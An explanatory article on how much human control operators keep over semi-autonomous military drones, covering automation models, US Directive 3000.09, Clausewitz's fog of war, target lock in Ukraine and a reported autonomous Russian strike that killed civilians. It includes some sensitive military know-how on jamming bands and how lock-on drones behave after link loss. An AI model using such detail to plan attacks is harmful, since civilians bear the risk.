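# Human control of semi-autonomous military drones and the fog of war

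## Semi-autonomous drones, their operators and the fog of war

A semi-autonomous military drone is an uncrewed aircraft that does part of its mission by itself but attacks only targets a person has selected. It may keep itself level, follow a route, pick out vehicles in its camera image or steer itself through the last seconds of an attack. Its operator, the person who controls or supervises it, may sit in a dugout a few kilometres from the target or in a cabin on another continent. Some of these drones fire missiles and return. Others, called loitering munitions, circle until they have a target and then fly into it.

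At first, operators flew drones by remote control. As the drones took over more of the flying, the operators' job changed. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015), a US Air Force laboratory report, described crews who had gone from flying their aircraft to supervising them. An operator who supervises a drone monitors different things, makes different decisions and makes different mistakes from one who flies it. Operators also work in combat, where people are unsure about the enemy, their own side, the surroundings and what will happen next. Soldiers call this uncertainty the fog of war, and many people expect better sensors and software to lift it.

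### One strike, seven functions

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small four-rotor drones in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how people and drones shared the work. Operators picked the final targets on their screens. Each drone carried software that could correct its flight path after the radio signal dropped, find and rank targets in its camera feed, and set off its charge on impact.

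An attack by one such drone involves seven jobs. Flying means keeping the drone stable, and navigating means getting it from the launch point to the airfield. Searching means looking over the airfield for aircraft, and recognising means telling a bomber from a transport plane or a fuel truck. Choosing means selecting one bomber over another beside it. Tracking means keeping the chosen bomber in view while the drone moves, and striking covers the final dive and the explosion.

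In Spiderweb, a person chose the targets. It is harder to say who searched for and recognised them, because the software could do both while the operators were also watching the picture. Just Security gives no detail on how far the operators relied on the software's ranking. This reliance matters a good deal because picking from a list that a program has already ranked is a different job from finding the bomber unaided, even though both involve choosing.

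The table sets out the usual division of work in a remotely piloted drone, a semi-autonomous drone and an autonomous weapon.

| Function | Remotely piloted drone | Semi-autonomous drone | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | Person, often with an autopilot's help | Machine | Machine |
| Navigating | Person | Machine, along a route or to an area that a person sets | Machine, within limits that a person sets before launch |
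| Searching | Person, through the camera | Person, machine or both | Machine |
| Recognising | Person | Machine suggests, person checks; or person alone | Machine |
| Choosing | Person | Person | Machine |
| Tracking | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Striking | Person | Machine, once a person has chosen the target | Machine, sometimes with a person able to stop it |

Real weapons do not fit neatly into the columns. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, were remotely piloted for most of the flight and semi-autonomous only for the final seconds, when they dived at the selected target and could pursue it even without a data link. Just Security describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without any operator. The description of the V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence,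 which is well placed to examine wreckage but is not a neutral party. Fully autonomous weapons already existed in the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy could detect radar transmitters and dive into them. This was possible because a radar emits a signal whenever it is switched on, and recognising a radio signal is much easier than recognising a man with a rifle.

Even in the right-hand column, people decide whether, when and where to launch the weapon. But nobody looks at the particular object it will hit and approves the strike.

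### Why one "level of autonomy" misleads

It is tempting to rank drones on a single scale from "manual" to "fully autonomous". The engineers and psychologists who study automation mostly gave this up long ago. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), split any task into four stages, and argued that designers can automate each of them a lot or a little, independently of the other three:

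- acquiring information: sensing the world and registering what is there;
- analysing information: combining and interpreting it, including predicting what comes next;
- deciding: selecting one action from the possible ones;
- acting: carrying out the selected action.

In a drone strike, searching is mainly acquiring information, recognising is mainly analysing it, and choosing is making the decision. Flying, navigating, tracking and striking are mostly action, but each also contains a small cycle of all four stages. For example, many times a second, an autopilot measures the aircraft's tilt, calculates how far it is from level, selects a correction and moves the controls, and people generally accept this automation.

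The three researchers used a ten-step scale for the decision stage. At step one the computer offers no help. At step two it lists all the options, at step three it lists a few of them, and at step four it suggests one. At step five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step six it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At steps seven to nine it acts first, and the steps differ only in whether it tells the person afterwards. At step ten it ignores the person.

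A single number for a drone's autonomy hides how the drone can go wrong, which is most of what one would want to know. Two imaginary drones might both be rated "about half" autonomous. The first has excellent recognition software that draws boxes around vehicles and ranks them, but the operator must steer it all the way into the target. Operators tend to look where the boxes are, so they may be misled if the software boxes the wrong things or misses the right ones. The second has no recognition software, but once the operator has marked something, it holds course to it automatically. It can go wrong if the situation changes after the operator has let go.

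Drone researchers often use another division, based on control loops. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a model by Mary Cummings and others with three nested loops. The innermost loop is flight control. The middle loop is navigation, which covers waypoints, timing and threats to avoid. The outermost loop covers the mission and the payload, meaning the camera or the weapon, and requires reasoning about the mission's purpose. Intervening in the innermost loop takes the most attention from the operator, so designers automate from the inside out. The operator also has to check that everything is working properly in all three loops, and keeps that job no matter how much else is automated.

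The division of labour between human and machine is best described function by function, and designers can automate each function separately. But mixing different degrees of automation can make a drone harder to operate. Porat and colleagues cite a simulation in which Gloria Calhoun and others varied the degree of automation for two closely linked tasks, assigning sensor jobs to drones and planning the drones' routes. People did better on both tasks when the degree of automation was the same in each. When it differed, they were more likely to lose track of which parts the machine was handling.

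A single label also misleads because the same hardware can have different amounts of autonomy on different days. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other Altius drones. Just Security reports that the company has marketed it as able to carry out a whole mission while the operator only supervises. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator in practice makes the final decision on every attack. Which description is right depends on the drone's settings and the orders given, not on the airframe. This is hard to judge from outside, as the Turkish Kargu-2 shows. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, apparently without a data link to its operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been acting autonomously. The manufacturer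 disputes that. People who examine a wreck can learn much more about what the drone was able to do than about what its users had told it to do.

The division of control can even shift in mid-flight. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, distinguish adaptive systems, which take over functions by themselves when the operator is overloaded, from adjustable ones, in which the operator decides when to hand over. In some missile defence systems, they add, a person can overrule the system until a critical moment, after which it fires by itself. They also think the word "autonomy" may be misleading for weapons. The dictionary defines it as freedom from outside control, but in their view all combat systems remain under ultimate human control, with the software subordinate to its supervisor as a soldier is to a commander. This view still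 fits semi-autonomous drones, though it has been harder to hold about all combat systems since the reports about the V2U.

### Supervisory control, in the loop and on the loop

In supervisory control, the machine does the steering, while the operator gives it goals, watches it carry them out and steps in when needed.

Hughes and colleagues built a small example around the escort of a road convoy. Several drones look ahead along the route, scout alternative roads, investigate traffic jams and check possible bottlenecks. One person could not fly them all by hand, so the operator gives them waypoints and autopilot commands and looks at the pictures they send. The researchers also wanted to let the operator write the mission's conditions in ordinary English, which software would turn into formal logic and use to check the drones' plans for violations. Much of the operator's skill then lies in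 specifying beforehand what the drones should do. A pilot who dislikes an aircraft's course can correct it directly, whereas a supervisor has to work out whether the drone has malfunctioned, has met something unexpected or is faithfully following its instructions.

Two forms of supervision matter most when the task is an attack. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. Researchers on automation call these management by consent and management by exception, and they correspond to steps five and six of the ten-step scale. If the operator doesn't respond because they are distracted, confused or dead, the attack goes ahead only under management by exception.

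The effect of losing the radio link depends on the operator's role. If the link fails before an operator in the loop has approved a target, the drone has no permission to attack. With an operator on the loop, the drone can carry on and the operator can no longer stop it, so it is effectively autonomous while the link is down. Target lock, which has spread widely in the war in Ukraine, is an intermediate case. It keeps a drone on course to a target its operator has marked, so if the link fails after the operator approves the attack, the attack goes ahead and nobody can withdraw the approval.

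Porat and colleagues describe an experiment in which Heath Ruff and others had people search for targets with several simulated vehicles, controlling them manually, by consent or by exception. People performed clearly better with control by consent than with either of the other methods. This suggests that waiting for approval does not necessarily reduce performance, contrary to what its critics usually assume. But the task was a simulated search without enemy fire. When the target is an incoming missile, approval may take all the time available to respond.

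Official language on human control is shifting. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a revision of US targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which relays the report, the document describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This reply is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice, and the systems in which AI initiates actions are still in the future.

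### The American definition

The most widely cited official definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not mention a human "in the loop." *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the policy was reissued in 2023, corrected the common belief that US policy banned autonomous weapons or required a human in the loop. It noted that the phrase had never appeared in the policy, and the 2023 text does not use it either.

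The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The difference is who chooses the targets. A semi-autonomous system may find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

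The definition is looser than it first appears, in three places. One is the word "intended", which means a drone can count as semi-autonomous even if it could choose its own targets, provided its users mean to employ it only against targets they have chosen. The classification matters because autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while a semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode needs neither approval.

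The definition also refers to a "specific target group". The department gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a difficult case in which aerial reconnaissance spots a tank formation and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it twenty minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. An operator did select the group, but it no longer exists, and the drones would have to decide which tanks had been part of it, a kind of judgement that the definition was supposed to leave to a person.

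The third is the treatment of homing missiles, including "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the operator after launch, and missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes such weapons as guided missiles that use autonomous functions against targets people have identified. Under the directive, they count as semi-autonomous if procedures make it as likely as possible that the selected target is the only one in view when the missile's seeker switches on. With a missile that locks on after launch, the operator selects the target by planning the missile's approach so that only that target should be in view, but something else may have moved into view by the time the seeker switches on.

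The 2012 version of the directive also had an explicit rule about link loss. Barnes and colleagues quote the rule, which required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that, if communications failed, it would not select and attack anything an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule. Most of its substance survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, since a weapon that selected its own targets after losing its link would no longer be semi-autonomous, but the definition classifies weapons without setting a design requirement as the old rule did.

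The whole directive is now under revision. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, worried about a revision that would compress testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force, which the directive requires weapons to allow (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, but public reporting up to early October shows no revised text, so the January 2023 wording is still the one to use.

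### What Clausewitz wrote about fog

Most discussions of the fog of war begin with a sentence from *On War*, an unfinished book by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. His widow published it from 1832. In the chapter on military genius, Clausewitz writes that war is the realm of uncertainty, and that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends lie in a fog (*Nebel*) of greater or lesser uncertainty. J. J. Graham, who made the first English translation, translated *Nebel* as "clouds". Clausewitz's point is that a commander needs a fine and penetrating mind to feel out the truth.

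Clausewitz also compares the commander's situation to twilight, in which things look larger than they are and strangely shaped, as they do in fog or moonlight. The commander therefore misses some things and sees others wrongly. More information does not reliably help, a problem familiar to anyone who has a live video feed. In the chapter on genius, Clausewitz observes that a commander in the middle of an operation keeps learning new facts but becomes less certain, because the facts arrive a few at a time and each one unsettles the plan again.

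Clausewitz wrote that many intelligence reports in war are contradictory, more are false, and most are doubtful. An inexperienced officer is lucky when reports contradict each other, because he then at least knows to be careful. He is far worse off when false reports confirm and add detail to one another, until he has to make a hurried decision that he soon finds was foolish.

Something very similar happened to Ray Ramos, an American officer, in Afghanistan in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls the twentieth hour of a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. All the inputs agreed, so he gave permission to fire. His men fired on the wrong place, and two American Rangers were wounded.

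No drone made that mistake, and Ramos does not think a machine should have made the decision for him. He does think that software that fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but by his own account the inputs he had did not contradict each other. Such software would have helped only if it had drawn on information he lacked, such as a reliable record of where every American was. If it had fused only the intercepts and the sightings, it would have produced the same conclusion with more confidence.

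Clausewitz also thinks chance affects war more constantly than any other human activity, and he says war most resembles a game of cards. Chance makes every circumstance more uncertain and disrupts the course of events.

Clausewitz uses "friction" to mean the accidents, delays and errors that separate real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War," he writes in Graham's translation, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey in four or five hours on a good road. The traveller finds no fresh horses at the first stop, then hilly country, bad roads and a dark night, and is glad to reach any lodging at all. Each mishap is ordinary, but they add up, and an army has far more of them than a traveller because it consists of many individuals who can each be late or mistaken. The same chapter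 describes literal fog, which keeps one side from seeing the enemy in time, a gun from firing when it should and a report from reaching the general.

Eugenia Kiesling, a historian at the US Military Academy, argued in *On War Without the Fog* (2001) that the phrase "the fog of war" comes largely from Clausewitz's readers. Clausewitz never made it a fixed expression, and the idea he developed was friction. Lonsdale Hale, a British officer, made an early use of the phrase as the title of a lecture in 1896. He meant commanders' ignorance of the strength and position of both their enemies and their friends.

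Kiesling is right that the phrase "fog of war" isn't Clausewitz's, though the idea is, since he wrote about uncertainty at length under several names. The choice of metaphor affects how people think about drones. Fog suggests that the object is there to be seen and that a better camera would reveal it. Friction includes problems that better vision doesn't solve. A drone that sees perfectly can still have a battery that runs down in the cold, a jammed radio and an operator who has been awake for twenty hours.

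### Five kinds of uncertainty

"Fog", then, covers several troubles that have different causes and need different remedies. At least five of them matter to a drone operator.

The simplest kind of uncertainty is missing information, where a fact exists but the operator doesn't have it. Suppose an operator has marked a parked bomber as the target, and the link to the drone fails ten seconds before impact. The drone holds its course. If a ground crew walks under the bomber's wing just before impact, nobody on the operator's side will know until afterwards, if at all. Better radios, more cameras and longer flights reduce this kind of uncertainty, which is the kind people usually have in mind when they praise what drones can do.

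Ambiguous information is visible to the operator but fits more than one explanation. Ramos gives the examples of a child crouching by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window, who could be holding washing or a gun. A sharper picture may show whether the figure has a gun, but it will not show what the child is doing, because all four explanations can produce the same pixels. Recognition software compares the image with patterns from its training data and returns a label and a probability. If the screen shows only the label, the image is still ambiguous but the operator no longer sees that it is.

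Enemies can create ambiguity deliberately through deception. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals, for instance about its position) and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, along with software and human errors, and requires tests against adversaries who adapt. Unlike bad weather, an enemy can study a drone's sensors and exploit their weaknesses. If a drone identifies bombers by their outline from above, an enemy who learns this can build plywood decoys with the same outline. Every drone with the same software has the same weakness, so a decoy that works once may keep working until someone changes the software, whereas human observers would be fooled in different ways. DefenseScoop quotes a further concern from Gallego's letter, that a foreign adversary could deliberately manipulate a hastily fielded system into hitting friendly troops or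 civilians so that the United States would lose its bases or its right to fly over a country.

Uncertainty about intentions and chance concerns things that have not happened yet. For example, a drone may film four men loading boxes into a pickup truck. Even if its camera is excellent and its software correctly identifies the men, boxes and truck, the operator still needs to know whether the men will drive to the front or to a market. They may not have decided, in which case there is no plan to discover. Events that no one intended add to the uncertainty, such as a bus turning into the street while the missile is in the air. Watching for longer can reveal habits that make it easier to guess what people will do, but it is still a guess, and people on the other side have good reason to change their habits if they know they are being watched.

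Outsiders forget that the fog of war includes uncertainty about one's own forces and machines. Hale included it in his definition, and it led to the two Rangers being wounded in Khowst. Drones add to this uncertainty because they do some things by themselves, so the operator has to keep track of whether the drone is still following the route, which mode it is in, and whether it has the intended target. Barnes and colleagues point out that the software's model of the world can drift away from the operator's, and that the software can misinterpret what a command was meant to achieve.

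In a laboratory resembling a control cabin, Porat and colleagues asked five experienced military drone operators to each monitor the condition of five simulated aircraft. Each aircraft had thirteen readings, which the operator compared by eye with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time, while also following its position on a map. Checking one aircraft took five minutes. Operators took three minutes on average to notice that an aircraft had strayed from its planned route, and thirteen minutes to find the source of a fault. They described the work as exhausting after less than an hour.

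The researchers then changed the display so that all five aircraft appeared at once and each reading was marked as normal, warning or fault. The check now took two minutes, and operators spotted a fault after about five seconds on average. They were no quicker to notice an aircraft leaving its route, and no better at working out where a fault had come from. The sample was only five people, and because all of them had tried the old display first, practice may account for some of the gain.

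## How the operator's decision changes when the drone finishes the attack

Most attack drones on the Ukrainian front still need a radio link until impact. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters whose pilot wears goggles showing video from the drone's camera. One signal carries the video to the pilot and another carries commands back. A jammer drowns out either signal by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. As the drone approaches its target, it usually gets farther from its pilot and closer to the enemy's jammers, and it drops low, where trees, buildings and hills block radio waves. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few seconds, when the pilot must steer most precisely.

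Drone makers first responded to jamming by changing radio frequencies. In 2023, FPV drones mainly used two frequency bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army Research Centre study that draws on 38 interviews. Over the next two years they spread across a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and digital links that hop between frequencies began to replace analogue ones. Jamming units cannot cover the whole range, but a pilot can't count on flying through a gap in coverage.

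Two other remedies for jamming remove the need for radio during the final approach. One is a hair-thin optical fibre that the drone unreels behind it. The fibre carries pictures and commands and cannot be jammed, so the operator can see the target and steer until impact. The other is target lock, which lets the drone finish the attack without the operator.

### The attack near Borysivka

Ukrainian units used Bumblebee, a small grey quadcopter with target lock, throughout 2025. The New York Times reported on it around the start of 2026. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) summarises that reporting, and VTC News, a Vietnamese outlet, recounts one attack in detail.

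A reconnaissance drone had seen signs that a Russian drone crew was moving into abandoned warehouses on the edge of Borysivka, a Russian-held village near the border. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming broke the links and the drones fell. A pilot called Lipa and a navigator called Bober made the third attempt with a Bumblebee.

Lipa flew the drone high over the village, with one of its two cameras pointed at the eastern side of a warehouse. Bober compared the picture with a digital map and confirmed the target. Lipa said "Locked" and flipped a switch, and the drone dived without further commands. Near the ground it lost all contact with the two men. Its software kept the warehouse in the frame and corrected its direction and speed, and a second drone filmed it hitting the outer wall and exploding. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt any Russian soldiers,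 but the position was no longer usable, and Lipa said the crew would have to move.

The attack shows that the function can work under jamming that had defeated ordinary drones, but it was an easy test in other ways. The target was a large, stationary warehouse, and the drone only had to hit the wall because the aim was to drive the crew out. The third drone may also have faced weaker jamming than the first two.

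### What the person and the machine each do

Many Ukrainian drones now have target lock, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who studies combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. He spoke to Business Insider, and several outlets relayed the interview, among them HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The details vary between drones, but an attack usually goes like this:

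1. The operator finds the target. Often a reconnaissance drone or another unit has already reported it, and the operator flies to the area and looks for it through the camera.
2. The operator marks the target, which tells the software what in the picture to follow. This is the decision to attack.
3. The software follows the target. It locates the target in each new picture and corrects the drone's course to keep heading for it.
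4. The link may fail. If it does, the drone carries on as before, while the operator loses the picture, the controls or both.
5. The drone strikes.

At the third step, the software guides the drone by the target's appearance. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) that it compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly towards the match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. Suppose the target is a parked army truck, and a farmer leans on it after the drone has locked on. The truck looks much the same in the camera images, so the drone keeps flying towards it.

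The first step is also changing. *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, opens with a user praising software that can detect a target a kilometre away, before a person can see it, and put a square around it.

After the fifth step, the operator may not know what the drone hit. The men at Borysivka knew because a second drone was filming, but without one it can be hard to find out. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, says in Novyny.LIVE's *Российские дроны с ИИ самостоятельно находят цели* that Russian online channels have offered money for videos of Shahed drones hitting their targets. He thinks the Russians need the footage to work out how well the drones' visual navigation performs. He is guessing at their motive, but his explanation makes sense for a drone that sends nothing back.

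### Hornet, TFL-1 and Spiderweb

The link can also fail without enemy interference. Hornet, a medium-range attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Zhluktenko says in the account on Dnes.bg, a Bulgarian news site, that steep dives and hard turns sometimes point the antenna away from the satellite and break the connection. A drone usually has to dive to hit something on the ground, so the attack can cut the link. Target lock allows Hornet to finish the dive if that happens.

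Some companies sell target lock as a separate module. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes one called TFL-1 that fits several types of drone. An army can therefore add target lock to drones it already has, so two drones that look the same from the ground may behave differently when jammed.

Descriptions of these products are often vague about who picks the target. Ukraine's defence ministry says the guidance system on LITAVR, a drone made by F-Drones, "identifies the target and autonomously guides the drone" to the strike. Read literally, this could mean that the software finds its own target. In HuffPost's version of the claim, the system identifies the *selected* target, which is ordinary target lock. In June 2026 the ministry also announced that a company had automated 95% of an interceptor drone's work. The system does the identifying, tracking and interception, but a person selects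 the enemy drone and orders the attack, so the remaining 5% includes the decision to attack.

Ukraine's account of Operation Spiderweb also leaves unclear whether operators chose every aircraft the drones hit. Ukraine says the operation hit 41 Russian aircraft, and that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, with warheads that went off automatically once they detected their targets. Just Security described operators picking the final targets on their screens. Both accounts can be true if each drone that lost its signal did so after its operator had picked an aircraft. If a drone lost its signal earlier, a person had chosen the airfield, the route and perhaps the type of aircraft, but the software selected the aircraft it hit. Ukraine has not said how many drones were in each situation, and its figure of 41 does not separate hits by drones that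 had lost contact from hits by drones that an operator steered to the end.

### From steering to selecting

Flying an ordinary FPV drone into a target takes a lot of skill. The pilot has to judge speed and angle through a shaky picture, correct for wind, and hit something that may be driving away. With target lock, the pilot no longer needs most of this skill for the last stretch, and correctly identifying a distant shape matters more.

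The operator also has to make that decision from a less detailed image. Suppose a drone's camera has no zoom, a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide. At 400 metres, a standing adult in the middle of the image is about three pixels tall, and a seven-metre truck seen from the side is about 11 pixels long. At 50 metres, the adult is about 22 pixels tall and the truck about 90 pixels long. An operator who locks on at 400 metres may recognise a truck but has almost no chance of seeing whether the person next to it has a rifle or a shovel.

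A pilot who steers to the end also starts with a poor image, but it gets clearer as the drone approaches the target. If the truck turns out to have a red cross on it, the pilot can turn the drone away. With target lock and a working link, the operator may still see the clearer image and step in, if the drone's controls allow it. If the link has failed, the drone's camera still captures clearer images as it approaches, but nobody sees them.

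Operators can reduce the problem by locking on later. But the longer they wait, the more likely the link is to fail before they have marked a target, and then the attack fails, as the first two did at Borysivka. Stronger jamming therefore pushes operators to decide earlier.

### Sixteen seconds

When the operator decides early, people can reach the target between the decision and the strike. Suppose a drone locks on to a parked truck 400 metres away and flies at 25 metres a second, and the link fails immediately after the lock. The drone needs 400 ÷ 25 = 16 seconds to reach the truck, and nobody can call it off during that time. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 16 × 1.5 = 24 metres in 16 seconds. Somebody who was 24 metres away when the operator decided, perhaps behind a house, can be standing at the truck when the drone arrives.

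If the warhead is dangerous within ten metres, anyone within 34 metres of the truck at the moment of the lock could walk into danger before the impact. The operator would therefore have to know where all these people are and guess where they are going.

If the link works to the end, the operator still can't abort at the last instant, because noticing a person and reacting takes time. If this takes two seconds, the last chance to abort comes 50 metres from the truck. A walker can cover only three metres after that, so the operator needs to worry about people within 13 metres of the truck instead of 34. That area is about a seventh of the size, and the operator can see it much more clearly.

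These numbers are for the worst case, in which the link fails right after the lock. If the link fails when the drone is 100 metres from the truck, the drone cannot be recalled for only the last four seconds, and a person on foot covers six metres in that time. A faster drone also leaves less time for things to change. Vehicles are a bigger problem than people on foot, because a car moving at ten metres a second covers 160 metres in the full 16 seconds. It could start well outside the camera's view of the target, behind a wood or around a bend.

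In those 16 seconds, soldiers beside the truck may also raise their hands, or a friendly patrol may reach it before the drone does. The software may also lose the truck behind a tree or smoke and have to find it again, which UNN's experts call automatic target reacquisition. If two similar trucks are parked side by side, the software could pick the wrong one. The drone would then hit something that no person had chosen, even though everyone involved had used it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

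### What target lock gains and what it costs

An ordinary drone that loses its link usually misses or crashes, but one with target lock continues the attack. The operator has lost control in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the drone does by default, which its designers choose. For example, Origin Robotics, a Latvian company that supplies Ukraine, makes an interceptor called Blaze that destroys itself if it loses its link. Blaze uses radar and computer vision to chase other aircraft once a person has confirmed the attack.

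| Type of drone | Who chooses the object it attacks | If the link fails | A person can stop the attack until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drone | Operator | It usually misses or crashes | Shortly before impact |
| FPV drone on an optical fibre | Operator | Jamming has no effect; a broken fibre usually ends the attack | Shortly before impact |
| Blaze interceptor | Operator confirms | It destroys itself | The link fails, which itself ends the attack |
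| Drone with target lock | Operator | It flies on to the marked target | The link fails, which may be right after the lock |
| Drone that searches by itself | Software, within limits that people set | It goes on searching | The link fails, or launch if it has no link |

The main argument for target lock is that it lets a drone hit its target despite jamming. Zhluktenko calls it quite useful because Ukrainian operators often lose their signal before impact. It also lets less practised pilots do jobs that used to need an expert. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and hopes that automation will leave each operator with fewer decisions and eventually let one person run several drones.

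Target lock can also make an attack more predictable, because a jammed drone keeps flying towards something that a person looked at and chose. Without target lock, a jammed drone may fall on a road or a house while still armed.

However, the operator loses the chance to abort in the last seconds. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because nobody seems to have published figures on how often pilots turn away that late. Such aborts may be rare on a stretch of front that civilians left long ago, but in a town or on a busy supply road they could be the only protection for a person who appears after the lock. It therefore makes sense to use target lock more freely against an isolated gun than against a van outside a shop. Whether marking the target gives the operator enough control over what follows depends on what the operator knew when marking it.

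### How often locked drones hit

Target lock probably raises the hit rate under heavy jamming because the drone can still steer. But there appear to be no public, independent figures on how often drones using target lock hit, and the available claims are about other measures.

Bumblebee's maker says in its documents that the drone had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025, and pilots told reporters that the number had since multiplied. These figures don't show how many attacks hit their targets, and the maker has an interest in the drone's reputation. The most disinterested opinion comes from Russian specialists, who had no reason to flatter a Ukrainian weapon. They took apart a damaged Bumblebee and wrote two technical reports, in which they called the drone mysterious, listed many limitations of what they took to be a prototype, and concluded that the technology would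 prove effective. However, they were examining a broken machine and had no record of its attacks.

Molloy cites an estimate that tactical drones as a whole cause 60 to 70% of Russia's equipment losses and about 80% of battlefield casualties. These figures don't measure the effect of target lock, since VTC News reports that drones under full human control are still the majority and cause most of the casualties.

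Even an honest hit rate would be hard to interpret unless the maker also described the jamming. In an invented example, jamming cuts the link to 60 of 100 ordinary drones before impact, and a skilled pilot hits with three quarters of the rest, for 30 hits. If the software on a locked drone hits half the time, with or without a link, 100 such drones score 50 hits. On a day without jamming, the pilot would score 75 hits and the software would still score 50.

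The choice of targets also affects hit rates. Commanders may save locked drones for targets that others have failed to hit, which makes the drones look worse than they are, or send them against buildings, which makes them look better. A useful test would send both kinds of drone against similar targets under the same jamming. It would also record what they hit, because a table of hits counts a locked drone that hits the right truck as a success even if a farmer has walked up to the truck before the strike.

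### Drones that choose after losing contact

Some drones in the war may go further than target lock and search for and choose a target after losing contact with their operators, or without ever having had it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale by June 2025, so this was rare at most. The evidence has grown since then, mostly about Russian drones and mostly from Ukrainians.

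The best-documented case is an attack on 6 July 2026 in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. According to these sources, Russian operators sent a drone towards a particular petrol station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the final target itself. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

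Wreckage from such drones contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for remote control. About five other drones flew with the one that killed the three people, and Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία* reports that none of them emitted radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them, but it doesn't show that they chose their own targets, since a drone can also fly to coordinates entered before launch without emitting radio signals. Stronger evidence that the drones chose targets is the unencrypted data on a computer module, which researchers say included pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of objects to recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products, but this doesn't establish what software they ran.

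*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes an attack in which, by the investigators' account, people chose the petrol station and the drone selected a tank within it. That is less autonomy than "fully autonomous" suggests, but clearly more than target lock, because nobody had marked a particular tank in the drone's picture. The drone also had no link, so nobody could call it off or steer it around the building, a consequence that the worked example leaves out.

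Beskrestnov says such drones are now common. In late October 2026 he told Novyny.LIVE that Russia's Molniya and Lancet drones and some versions of the Geran can find and attack targets without an operator, as the V2U can. A user can tell a drone to find a railway line, follow it to a train and hit the locomotive, or to look for a warehouse, which the drone recognises by its shape and the lorries nearby. He counts dozens of Molniya attacks a day around Zaporizhzhia with "such technologies". But he was describing drones that navigate by camera as well as drones that choose targets, and it is unclear how many did both.

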